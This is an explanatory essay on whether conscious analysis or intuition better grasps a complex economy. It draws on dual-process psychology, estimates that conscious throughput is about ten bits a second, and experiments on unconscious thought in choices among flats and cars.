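# Can Conscious Reasoning Understand a Complex Economy? Analysis, Intuition and Common Sense

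## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

An economy consists of people, firms and governments whose choices affect one another through prices, wages, debts and expectations. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how well people can understand an economy by thinking about it. One sceptical argument starts from psychology. Conscious reasoning, the deliberate, step-by-step thought that a person attends to and can report, is slow and handles roughly one thing at a time. Unconscious processing, which is everything the brain does with information outside awareness, handles far more at once. Because an economy has many interacting parts, people who accept the argument conclude that conscious analysis will miss most of what matters, and that intuition or common sense may be a better guide.

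The argument is part of a wider dispute over whether common sense or careful analysis works better for social questions, and whether the answer differs for physics and engineering. In a passage that appeared in The Dish's *The Paradox Of Common Sense* (2011), the sociologist Duncan Watts observed that politicians and economic policy-makers tend to regard their problems as "not rocket science", yet people have become much better at rocket science than at managing an economy.

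### The argument in five steps

1. Conscious reasoning is serial and low in capacity.
2. Unconscious processing has far more capacity.
3. An economy has too many interacting parts for conscious reasoning to follow.
4. So conscious analysis of an economy fails.
5. So people should prefer intuition or common sense when they judge economic matters.

Shorter versions of the argument circulate widely as advice about decisions in general. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the popular form, in which people facing complex decisions should go with their gut or sleep on it because the conscious mind can hold only about seven pieces of information. The forum post *Trust your intuition* argues in a few lines that we should do so because the unconscious deals with much more information than we are aware of.

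Step 5 does not follow from step 4. If conscious analysis of an economy fails completely, then the people who analyse it do not understand it, but nothing follows about the people who trust their gut. Being unable to work out the time of high tide from the positions of the sun and moon does not give someone a feel for it. A fisherman who has worked the same harbour for thirty years may well have that feel because he has watched thousands of tides. The argument needs a further premise, that people's intuition has learned something true about economies, and a large capacity does not establish that it has.

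Daniel Kahneman made his name with studies of error in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein with studies of experienced professionals who decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that to assess how good an intuitive judgement is likely to be, one should ask how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn its regularities. Neither question concerns capacity. The complexity in step 3 may count against intuition as well as analysis, since regularities that depend on many interacting parts are hard to learn from experience.

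The word "fails" in step 4 also needs defining. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the sciences of complex phenomena can offer only "explanations of the principle" and "pattern predictions", which describe the general kind of event to expect but not the particular event. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, argues that this limit arises because nobody can hope to collect all the facts a full explanation would require. If "fails" means only that no analyst can predict next year's exact price of wheat, then step 4 is probably true, but an analyst could still know that a cap on the price of bread will tend to empty the shelves. If "fails" means that analysis gives no guidance at all, the first three steps are too weak to establish step 4.

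Theorists can make the same mistake in the other direction, by assuming that a theory is right because it refutes common sense. Club Troppo's *to overcome commonsense and at the same time to be wrong* (2019) reproduces a passage by John Maynard Keynes on the mercantilists, who wrote on trade before classical economics. Keynes thought that they had noticed the problem of depression but could not analyse it, and that the classical economists then chose premises under which the problem could not arise. In his view, classical theory overcame the beliefs of the "natural man" but was still wrong.

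### The capacity argument in economics

Richard Curtin (2021), in *Nonconscious cognitive reasoning*, applies the difference in capacity to economic behaviour. He cites estimates of 11.2 million bits a second for nonconscious processing and 40 for conscious processing (a bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options). From these he concludes that conscious thought has a high opportunity cost, the value of whatever the thinker gives up by using it here, because a person who deliberates about one decision cannot deliberate about another. Economists usually treat thinking as free. People therefore leave most decisions to nonconscious processing and keep deliberation for what is new or has changed sharply.

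His examples come from everyday life. A shopper does not consciously review every price, but she notices an unusually large increase and may switch brands. A commuter who has driven his usual route cannot say afterwards whether a particular light was green, but he remembers the dog that ran into the road. A new driver has to pay attention to everything, because nonconscious skill develops slowly and only through practice.

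Curtin describes nonconscious learning as a process of association. Without any theory to guide it, the brain registers how often events occur and which of them go together, and the learner cannot report having done so. He cites experiments in which people learned to run a simulated sugar factory but could not state its rules. In another experiment, subjects watched sixty advertisements on a screen while seventy-five price changes for five stocks went by. The experimenters had told them the stocks were only a distraction. Afterwards the subjects ranked the five stocks correctly by performance but could not accurately recall the prices. The result is striking, but ranking the stocks is much less than knowing why their prices moved.

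Curtin does not take step 5. He holds that conscious and nonconscious reasoning are equally accurate and have the same biases, that they work together in most decisions, and that the ability to deliberate is people's most valuable mental resource. His subject is also narrower than the argument requires. He writes about decisions people make within an economy, such as what to buy. A shopper meets thousands of prices and soon finds out when she has paid too much, but nobody gets that kind of practice judging how a tariff affects a country's employment. Curtin adds that the brain's innate sense of number does not cover negative numbers and fractions, so people must learn them and handle them consciously. Much economic policy involves such numbers, in the form of deficits and rates.

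### Two systems, and two distinctions

Steps 1 and 2 are familiar largely because of the two-systems account of thought, which Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He took the labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. In the book's first chapter, printed separately as *Of 2 Minds*, Kahneman defines System 1 as operating automatically and quickly, with little effort and no sense of control. System 2 directs attention to mental work that requires effort. His example is 17 × 24. Most readers see at once that 123 and 12,609 are far off, but they cannot rule out 568 without doing the calculation, which requires keeping intermediate results in mind while working out the next (the answer is 408). System 1 covers inborn abilities, such as noticing that one object is farther away than another, and abilities gained through long practice, such as a chess master's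 ability to see a strong move. Kahneman warns that the two systems are useful fictions, and that "System 2 calculates products" is shorthand that describes a kind of activity without explaining it.

The five-step argument assumes that conscious thinking is also slow, serial and limited, and that unconscious thinking is also fast, parallel and high in capacity. Specialists no longer treat these features as a package. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define the two types of thinking by fewer features. Type 2 thinking, the reflective kind, uses working memory (the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about) and lets the thinker consider hypothetical situations. Type 1 processes run automatically and do not need working memory. Speed, capacity and consciousness often go along with one type or the other but do not define it. Both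 men had by then dropped the "System" labels, which suggest that exactly two brain systems produce the two kinds of thinking. They also call it a fallacy that Type 1 processes always cause bias and Type 2 processes always produce the right answer.

That is still roughly where the theory stands. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, review a continuing dispute over why the features should cluster at all, and report the more recent view that neither type is inherently rational or irrational. The psychologist Wim De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, questions another common assumption, that intuition and deliberation each produce answers the other cannot.

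Shea and Frith (2016), a philosopher and a neuroscientist, offer the most useful correction to the argument about economies in *Dual-process theories and consciousness*. They begin with two bodies of research that seem to conflict. In some studies, people do worse when they become aware of what they are doing, as expert athletes do when they attend to their own movements. In others, people who answer a problem quickly get it wrong and do better with time to deliberate. The best-known example of the second kind is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

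Shea and Frith remove the conflict by asking separately whether the information a person's brain works on is conscious and whether the process is automatic or deliberate.

| | Automatic process | Deliberate process |
|---|---|---|
| Non-conscious information | Type 0: the hand corrects its reach as the target moves | Possibly empty |
| Conscious information | Type 1: "10 cents" comes to mind | Type 2: the person works out 5 cents |

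Type 0 processing, which is non-conscious and automatic, can perform close to optimally in familiar domains, after a long history of feedback, and on a narrow range of information. In one experiment, people's hands corrected rapidly when a target changed position but not when it changed colour. Shea and Frith suspect that Type 0 processing is poor at combining information from areas that a person has not encountered together before. Deliberate reasoning needs much less prior experience but much more computation.

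When a pollster asks someone about rent control, the person understands the question consciously, and an answer comes to mind at once, also consciously. In Shea and Frith's scheme this is Type 1, a quick shortcut applied to a conscious question, and it can go wrong as "10 cents" does. The enormous capacity in step 2 covers all the senses and is used largely for seeing, moving and the like, so it is weak evidence that a gut answer about rents has taken account of builders, landlords, lenders and tenants who have not yet moved to the city.

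### What counts as intuition, common sense and analysis

An intuition is a judgement that a person reaches without being able to report the steps. This definition covers judgements as different as a novice's first reaction to an economic question and an expert's trained recognition. In *We know more than we can tell*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes intuition as a form of unconscious intelligence that emerges from years of experience. He does not set it against reason, since a physician's hunch starts the deliberate search for the illness.

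People also appeal to inherited custom, the rules of conduct that a society follows without anyone having worked out why they serve it. Hayek (1967) held in *Degrees of explanation* that such rules support more social and economic complexity than any central planner could achieve deliberately. Custom differs from a hunch because any learning behind it took place over generations, not in one person's head. Hayek did not extend his respect for custom to instinct. The paper *Folk Economics* opens with a passage from his last book, in which he wrote that human instincts suited life in small roving bands, not the surroundings and numbers in which people now live. So the missing premise, that intuition has learned something true about economies, may hold for custom but not for first reactions, and each needs a separate defence.

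"Common sense" is similarly ambiguous, as an exchange between two economists in August 2014 shows. Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib that common sense is "almost useless in the field of economics". His example was Ricardian equivalence, the idea that people save more when their government borrows more, because they expect to pay for the debt later. Sumner took no side on whether the idea is true, but reported that almost all his students find it implausible. He then asks them whether they expect to receive all the Social Security benefits the government has promised them, and almost all expect less. When he asks whether that makes them more likely to save for retirement, almost all say yes. Together, these answers come close to the idea they had rejected.

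Bryan Caplan replied, also on Econlib, that Sumner had won his students over by appealing to their common sense. In the comments, Sumner proposed replacing "common sense" with "our initial instincts" about an issue as people usually frame it. That concession removes much of the disagreement, because the students' first reactions failed in Sumner's classroom but their common sense did rather well after two well-chosen questions. The forum post *two guts* similarly distinguishes a "snap gut" from a "reflective gut" that has had time to take everything in.

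Finally, analysis is judgement by explicit steps, and what it can handle depends greatly on whether those steps take place only in the head. Kahneman remarks that a reader could solve 17 × 24 with paper and pencil, if not without them. The paper holds the intermediate results, so the reader doesn't have to remember them. Computer models help in the same way. An article on Resilience about system dynamics, a method of simulating how the parts of a system change together over time, acknowledges that the human mind can manage only a few parameters. It has the computer track the variables while the modeller watches how the whole system behaves. Shea and Frith also note that deliberate thinkers can report their steps, which lets others share their expertise and lets groups solve problems that their members' quick judgements cannot.

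Steps 1 to 3 are therefore strongest against analysis done in the head. Analysis with data and a formal model (a set of stated assumptions whose consequences someone works out by mathematics or computer) may still fail, but for other reasons, such as wrong assumptions or Hayek's missing data. The limited capacity of conscious thought still matters, because a person has to choose the assumptions and interpret the output.

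Writers disagree about whether common sense or analysis is better for understanding social systems in general. Some favour common sense. Caplan leans this way in another Econlib post, where he objects that its failure far outside ordinary experience is no reason to distrust it within it. Others, like Sumner, favour analysis because economic behaviour so often defies what seems plausible. A third group thinks neither does well. An essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2017) calls this view "dumb-dumb economics", in which policymakers understand no more than the public whose behaviour they hope to steer.

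## How much can conscious thought handle at once?

The first step of the sceptical argument claims that conscious reasoning handles little information each second, and that it handles one thing at a time. Psychologists have studied both claims since at least the 1950s. The best-known recent estimate of the speed comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, in which the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) conclude that human throughput is about 10 bits a second. They collected published measurements and competition records from most of a century, including reaction-time studies and memory contests, and calculated a rate for each, without running new experiments.

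### Measuring throughput

Throughput is the amount of information that a person turns into distinct choices or actions each second. A choice among eight equally likely options takes three bits, and a choice among 1,024 takes ten. When some options are likelier than others, an observer can often guess the outcome, and learning it supplies less information. The standard measure is the entropy that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined:

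H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option, and the sum runs over all the options. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, while a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47.

Human behaviour is harder to count, because the answer depends on how finely the observer measures it. An observer who records a toe scratch to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre will find far more different scratches than one who records it to the nearest centimetre. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by considering only behaviour that serves a definite task. For a typist copying a manuscript, pressing different keys counts as different actions, but a keystroke that takes 91 milliseconds is the same action as one that takes 92. They treat such variation in timing as noise and subtract it.

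An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. A keyboard with 32 equally likely keys would give 5 bits a character, but English is highly predictable: a reader who has seen "the econom" has few ways to go on. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries only about 1 bit a character. So the typist's throughput is:

2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

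Expert typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random letters. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister put the same result another way, saying that in the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters. Most people type more slowly. According to The New York Times (2024), a Finnish team that analysed the typing of 168,000 volunteers found an average of 51 words a minute, which by the same calculation is just over 4 bits a second.

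Perhaps the typist is limited by finger speed. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates seeing from moving, and chose blindfolded speedcubing. Competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, about 5.5 of which he spent studying the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, while his hands did very little. The need to remember the cube might still have limited his speed. In another contest, however, competitors study a shuffled pack of cards and begin to recall its order only five minutes after they first see it. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder studied it for 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second, so having to remember for much longer did not lower the rate.

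Here is a selection of Zheng and Meister's figures.

| Activity | Duration | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | minutes | about 5 |
| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 |
| Memorizing a pack of cards | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
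| Reading English | minutes | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | under a minute | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | half a second | 30 to 50 |

The figures range from about 5 to about 50 bits a second, so "ten" is a rough summary, and the highest figures need careful interpretation. The object-recognition figure comes from half-second glimpses, a pace that nobody has to sustain for long. The reading figure assumes that the eye takes in seven to nine new letters each time it pauses, four or five times a second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, give a typical reading speed for non-fiction of 238 words a minute, which is about 20 bits a second by the calculation used for the typist. The speech figure counts sounds, many of which a listener could predict. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper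 on comparing speech with animal communication, cites an estimate of about 13 bits a second when the same speech is counted by words.

Other measurements are lower than ten bits a second. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) studied cognitive control, the ability to select and prioritize what reaches the conscious mind. They varied how uncertain the signals were and how long people saw them, and in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* they estimated the capacity of cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits a second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using an ordinary mouse reached about 5 or 6. Zheng and Meister consider many of their own estimates accurate to within a factor of two. These results are all consistent with the claim that conscious throughput is low.

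In the sceptical argument, Curtin's figure of 11.2 million bits a second for nonconscious processing is less secure than the 40 bits a second for conscious processing. The smaller figure matches a set of estimates from the 1980s that Xie and Alanwar reproduce. The same set gives 10 million bits a second for vision, 1 million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste, which add up to about 11.2 million. The larger figure estimates what the senses deliver to the brain and does not measure unconscious reasoning.

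### One line of thought at a time

A low rate would matter less if people could think many slow thoughts at once, but the evidence indicates that they cannot. Meister told Scientific American (*The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*) that 1,000 parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits a second, would narrow the gap between thought and the senses, although the total of 10,000 bits a second would still be far below the billion or so that the senses deliver.

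Some of the evidence that conscious thought handles one thing at a time comes from experiments in which two tasks compete. People are consistently delayed in performing the second task, an effect psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Chess players show a similar limit even when no movement interferes. Examining several lines of play at once would be a great advantage when the clock is running, yet studies show that even grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Similarly, a guest at a party hears every voice in the room but can follow only one conversation, although Zheng and Meister point out that following many would be more useful.

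Nobody knows why deliberate thought is serial. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for scarce mental resources, but Zheng and Meister find no convincing proposal for what the scarce resource is. A simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons can reproduce simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of the brain's outer layer. They discuss a speculative evolutionary explanation, in which nervous systems first served to steer an animal that could be in only one place at a time, and human thought inherited the arrangement. The finding that deliberate thought is serial rests on behaviour and doesn't depend on this explanation.

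Thinking about a policy is serial in the same way. Someone considering a cap on rents can work out how landlords will respond, then tenants, then builders. When she gets to the builders, she must still remember what she concluded about the landlords, because fewer flats to let would change what builders want to do. Her reasoning is therefore also limited by how much she can hold in mind.

### Working memory, chunks and paper

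The "seven pieces of information" in popular advice come from a classic article by the psychologist George Miller. *Artificial Stupidity* summarizes the article as putting the capacity of working memory at 7 ± 2 items. The psychologist Nelson Cowan later argued that the capacity is about four when experimenters stop people from rehearsing or grouping the items.

Grouping matters because the limit applies to chunks, which are units a person already knows, and a chunk can be large. The letters GDPVATIMFECB are twelve items to someone who does not recognize them, but only four (GDP, VAT, IMF and ECB) to someone who reads the financial pages. People also build chunks as they go. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly had to identify the same abstract figure. One pair began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and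 ended with "the ice skater". Memory champions use a more laborious method, in which they imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items along the way.

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that a skilled Rubik's cube solver may face only a few decisions at a given moment, such as which learned sequence to use next. Each decision sets off a chunk of precise movements that the solver does not have to choose separately. An economist who thinks "this is a tax on a good that people will buy anyway" is doing something comparable, because the phrase brings with it a worked-out analysis of who ends up paying.

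Chunks hide the details inside them. Thinking of "the banks" lets a person reason about thousands of firms as if they were one, which leads to mistakes when some are lending freely and others are close to failure. People may also attach different chunks to the same word. One study that Xie and Alanwar cite found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, though each person assumed that the others shared their meaning. People are unlikely to agree more closely on what "inflation" or "the deficit" means.

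Writing loosens the limit on memory in a different way. Paper makes 17 × 24 manageable, and it helps in the same way with the effects of a rent cap. An analyst can give each affected group its own column, work through the columns over a week, then go back and notice that the entry for builders contradicts the entry for landlords. Writing does not make her read faster or let her consider two columns at once. Other aids, such as formal models and market prices, go further by doing some of the combining for her.

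### Does the estimate leave out most of the brain?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and a colleague, Pruszynski, responded in print in 2025 with *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, cites their article as an example of resistance to the estimate.

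Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, offers a rough figure for movement. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each ten positions, and samples them ten times a second. A choice among ten positions takes about 3.3 bits, so describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. This overstates the information, because it treats each joint's position as independent of the other joints and of its own previous position. A walker's hips and knees move together, and her posture closely resembles her posture a tenth of a second ago. Accounting for this predictability, as the estimate of 1 bit a character does for English, would remove most of the 465 bits. Still, staying upright on rough ground requires constant small corrections, which a measure based on typing does not count.

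Zheng and Meister's definition deliberately leaves out these corrections because they do not change the outcome of the typist's task. The two sides may fit together if, as in Jiang's account, a person selects a goal slowly, and trained movement programs, the spinal cord and feedback from the senses carry it out quickly. The 10 bits would then describe only the choice of goal. Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks and memories, where he called the argument "pretty airtight". His objection therefore supports the claim that unconscious processing does much more than conscious thought, but the extra work he has in mind is balance and movement. Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning takes in much either.

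Another doubt is that all the measurements come from behaviour, so, as Jiang notes, they could miss a faster internal stream of plans and meanings. Many people feel that they have such a stream, but Zheng and Meister consider this an illusion. They argue that because a person could turn to any one of a great many thoughts in the next second, all of them seem to be present at once. They use the game of Twenty Questions as a check, since the player only has to think of something. If the guesser usually wins with twenty yes-or-no questions, the player chose from about a million things (2²⁰) within a few seconds, which again is 10 bits a second or less. Feats of memory that look like exceptions also involve low rates. One artist paints whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would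 have taken in about 4 bits a second. A faster internal stream remains possible, but nobody has yet measured one.

### What ten bits a second allows

A person who works 2,000 hours a year at 10 bits a second handles 72 million bits (10 × 3,600 × 2,000). Eight bits make a byte, so that is 9 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs from a phone.

Nobody could follow an economy price by price at this rate. Suppose recording one price takes 20 bits, enough to single out one possibility from about a million. The whole working year would then cover 3.6 million prices, one every two seconds, with no time left to think about any of them. A large online retailer can list more products than that. Raising the rate to 50 bits a second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, would bring the total to 18 million, which would not change the conclusion. Even a person who was given all the facts that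 Hayek thought nobody could collect would be unable to read them all.

Understanding a principle is a different kind of task. "Hold a price down and people will want more than sellers will offer" has about 70 characters. At 1 bit a character, that is about 70 bits, which a fast typist copies in seven seconds. Yet the principle applies to bread, rented flats and goods that nobody has invented yet. The sentence can be this short because the reader already knows what prices and sellers are. Throughput measures how fast new choices arrive. It leaves out the reader's knowledge of prices and the typist's knowledge of English, so a choice that arrives slowly can still draw on years of learning.

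That learning also fits within the limit. By the calculation used for the typist, an economics textbook of 300,000 words contains about 1.5 million bits, which would take about 42 hours to copy, or 2 per cent of the working year. Students need far longer to understand it, partly because they have to learn to recognize exceptions to its principles. For example, a price cap can increase the amount sold when a single seller has been keeping the price high by selling less. But students can learn these exceptions through practice and argument, and the other 98 per cent of the year leaves plenty of time for that.

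Bad principles can be just as brief. "Imports destroy jobs" takes two seconds to type. To judge whether it is true in a particular case, a person has to work out, one at a time, what happens to exports, to the prices that other firms pay for materials, and to the people who lose their jobs.

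## Does unconscious thought handle complicated choices better?

Preferring intuition on economic questions makes sense only if the large capacity of unconscious processing helps with hard problems. Psychologists have tested whether it does, mostly with choices among flats, cars and flatmates. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, set out the theory behind most of these tests in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought* (2006). They compared a conscious capacity of 10 to 60 bits a second with about 11.2 million for the whole human system, and concluded that people should leave complicated decisions to the unconscious.

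### What the 11.2 million bits measure

The 11.2 million bits are mostly visual input, and the total depends on where in the nervous system a researcher measures. Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. About a million nerve fibres then carry the signal to the brain. At 50 pulses a second and 2 bits a pulse, they can carry at most 100 million bits a second, so the eye compresses the signal at least tenfold. None of these numbers measures how well the brain compares two flats.

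Dijksterhuis had already conceded in *Think Different* (2004) that a vast capacity "does not necessarily imply useful work", noting that some very powerful computers only sort mail by postcode.

Zheng and Meister approach the same problem by asking how much the visual system learns from everything it takes in. They use a well-known experiment in which researchers raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical black and white stripes. Because a kitten can tilt its head, it saw stripes up to about 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees. In ordinary surroundings, lines occur at all orientations across 180 degrees. The stripes did alter the wiring of the kittens' visual brains. Suppose that the brains absorbed the new surroundings perfectly. They then learned that lines fall within 40 degrees out of a possible 180, and the information in that fact is:

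log₂(180 / 40) = log₂ 4.5 ≈ 2 bits

The kittens learned roughly two bits from the stripes, no matter how many bits a second their eyes delivered. The same fact held in every part of the scene, so they had nothing more to learn about each spot. This calculation covers one simple feature of vision, and other unconscious learning may be richer. Zheng and Meister accept that some unconscious route could bring more information into the brain, but they have found no convincing proposal for one.

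### The theory and its concession

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren define unconscious thought as thought about a problem while attention is elsewhere. Someone compares Florida and Tuscany for a holiday, cannot decide, and spends a day on other things. Then the thought "It's going to be Tuscany!" comes to mind. That thought is conscious, but they argue that unconscious thought turned the indecision into a preference. Their idea goes further than the quick reactions described in the two-systems account, because it involves mental work that continues for minutes or days.

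Their theory has six principles, four of which matter most for judgement. According to the capacity principle, conscious thought can handle only part of the information in a complicated choice, while unconscious thought can handle nearly all of it. According to the bottom-up principle, conscious thinkers start from an expectation and notice what fits it, while unconscious thought builds a judgement gradually from the details. In the experiments behind this principle, students read about a Moroccan man whose behaviour partly matched a stereotype and partly contradicted it. Students who then thought carefully about him judged him more stereotypically and remembered more of the matching details than the contradicting ones. Students who did a distracting task instead judged him more neutrally and remembered more of the contradicting details.

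Dijksterhuis and Nordgren's weighting principle holds that unconscious thought gives each feature roughly the importance it deserves, while conscious thought gives too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. The evidence for this principle is uneven. Dijksterhuis asked students how much they cared about various qualities in a flatmate and compared the answers with their ratings of three imaginary flatmates. The match between answers and ratings did not differ significantly between students who had thought consciously and students he had distracted. A later experiment with art posters gave a clearer result. Students who chose a poster after nine minutes of distraction were happier with it some weeks later than students who had thought for nine minutes, and they wanted twice as much money to sell it.

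In their rule principle, Dijksterhuis and Nordgren concede that only conscious thought can follow an exact rule, while unconscious thought gives rough estimates. Multiplying 13 by 14, for example, requires conscious thought. If a tenant has set a rent limit of €600, a flat at €595 is acceptable and one at €605 is not, but to unconscious thought the two rents are virtually the same. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren also interpret the stock-price experiment that Curtin cites as rough estimation without arithmetic.

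Economies contain many thresholds like the €600 rent. A bank with assets 1 per cent above its debts is solvent and one with assets 1 per cent below is not, although a rough impression of the two would be almost identical.

A more recent experiment supports the concession. In 2012 the psychologists Ric and Muller reported that people could follow an instruction they never consciously saw. When the word "add" and then the digits 2 and 3 flashed up too briefly to notice, people responded faster to a 5. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, repeated the experiment with three times as many trials and a stricter check that people could not see the words and digits. They tested 269 people, but 74 could detect the hidden material and others gave too few usable answers, which left 126. They found no effect in this group, in all 195 people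 who could not detect the material, or in a second experiment closer to the original. So far, nobody has reliably shown that people can follow an unseen instruction to add two digits.

### Jams, flats and cars

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren trace their research to a finding that giving reasons can make judgements worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to a book excerpt by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks in The MIT Press Reader, all the students tasted five jams. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about their choice of university subject. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' was 0.55 for those who wrote about their subject and 0.11 for those who explained their jam preferences, where 0 means no relation and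 1 a perfect one.

Wilson and Schooler found something similar when 243 students chose courses. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion, and so did students who rated every feature of every course. They argue that searching for reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating many features makes the options look more alike.

Newell and Shanks doubt that we can learn much about the unconscious from these results. Most of the jam tasters gave their reasons only after trying all five jams, so they wrote from memory. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the question. Newell and Shanks also describe an experiment by the psychologist Nalini Ambady, in which viewers judged how effective teachers were from ten-second clips. Viewers who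 spent a minute listing reasons did much worse than the others, but those who counted backwards from 1,000 in nines while watching did no better than those who simply gave a rating.

The harm from giving reasons also depends on the person already having a good judgement. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that students who analysed their reasons for choosing a poster were later less satisfied with it. They assume that people often form satisfactory preferences when left to themselves. That is reasonable for jam, because people can taste which one they like before they start reasoning. A person who wonders how a tariff will affect employment has no such sensation to rely on.

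Dijksterhuis added distraction to the design. In his first experiment, 63 students read 48 statements about four imaginary flats in Amsterdam, 12 for each flat, in random order for four seconds each. One flat had eight good features and four bad ones, another had the reverse, and the other two had six of each. Some students rated the flats at once, some rated them after three minutes of thinking about them, and the rest did so after three minutes of a demanding memory task with digits, which kept them from thinking about the flats. On a ten-point scale, the distracted students rated the best flat 1.23 points above the worst. The gap was 0.44 for students who had thought and 0.47 for those who had answered at once. Dijksterhuis originally reported that the difference between the distracted and deliberating students fell short of statistical significance, but he and Nordgren later wrote that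 the distracted students had done significantly better.

The percentages they cite come from his second experiment, in which 94 students chose among four flats with 15 features each. The best flat had eight good features and four bad ones, and each of the others had five good and six bad; the rest were neutral. The best flat was chosen by 16 of the 27 students who were distracted first (59 per cent), 16 of the 34 who thought first (47 per cent) and 12 of the 33 who chose immediately (36 per cent). If three of the distracted students had picked another flat, their group would have done about as well as the group that thought first. The only difference in correct choices that Dijksterhuis reported as significant was between distraction and immediate choice, and his test counted only differences in the predicted direction.

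He also asked the students how they had decided. Among those who had thought about the choice, 27 per cent said they had made a global judgement, compared with 56 per cent of those he had distracted. The rest said they had based their choice on one or two features. This fits the capacity principle, although it relies on people's own accounts of how they chose.

A 2006 study of car choices in *Science* found a much larger gap. After distraction, 60 per cent of people chose the best of four cars, compared with 25 per cent after deliberation, which is the rate expected from guessing. Each group had 20 people.

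Newell and Shanks object to how such experiments define the "best" car. Counting features can make the number of cupholders as important as fuel economy. When they and other researchers asked people how much each feature mattered, most people had chosen the option their own ratings predicted, whether they had thought it over, waited or answered at once.

The procedure also puts deliberation at a disadvantage, because the features vanish from the screen before the thinking starts and people have to deliberate from memory. In an experiment in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, conscious thought with a memory aid led to better complicated choices than conscious thought without one. Distraction did not do significantly better than unaided thought. This suggests that much of the trouble with conscious thought in these experiments was forgetting.

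### What happened in larger tests

Other laboratories reported mixed results, and in 2011 Strick, Dijksterhuis and other proponents of the theory pooled a large collection of published and unpublished experiments. They found an average advantage for distraction of 0.218 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ), with an uncertainty range of 0.130 to 0.307. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen distracted person would do better than a randomly chosen deliberating person about 56 times in 100. The advantage was larger under some conditions, such as when the features of each option appeared together and when the distraction was a word-search puzzle.

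The mixed results could therefore mean that the effect is real but appears only under the right conditions, or that chance produced it in small experiments. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, found no significant advantage in four experiments that followed the proponents' recommendations, but each had only 24 to 48 participants and could have missed a modest effect. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then repeated one of these experiments with 399 students.

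Each student chose once among four cars and once among four flats, making one choice after thinking and the other after a three-minute word search. Each option had 12 features, of which nine were good in the best option and three in the worst. Students chose the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after thinking and 61.9 per cent after the word search. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 30 times in 100. On each student's first choice alone, the rates were nearly equal (55.6 per cent after thinking, 55.2 after the word search).

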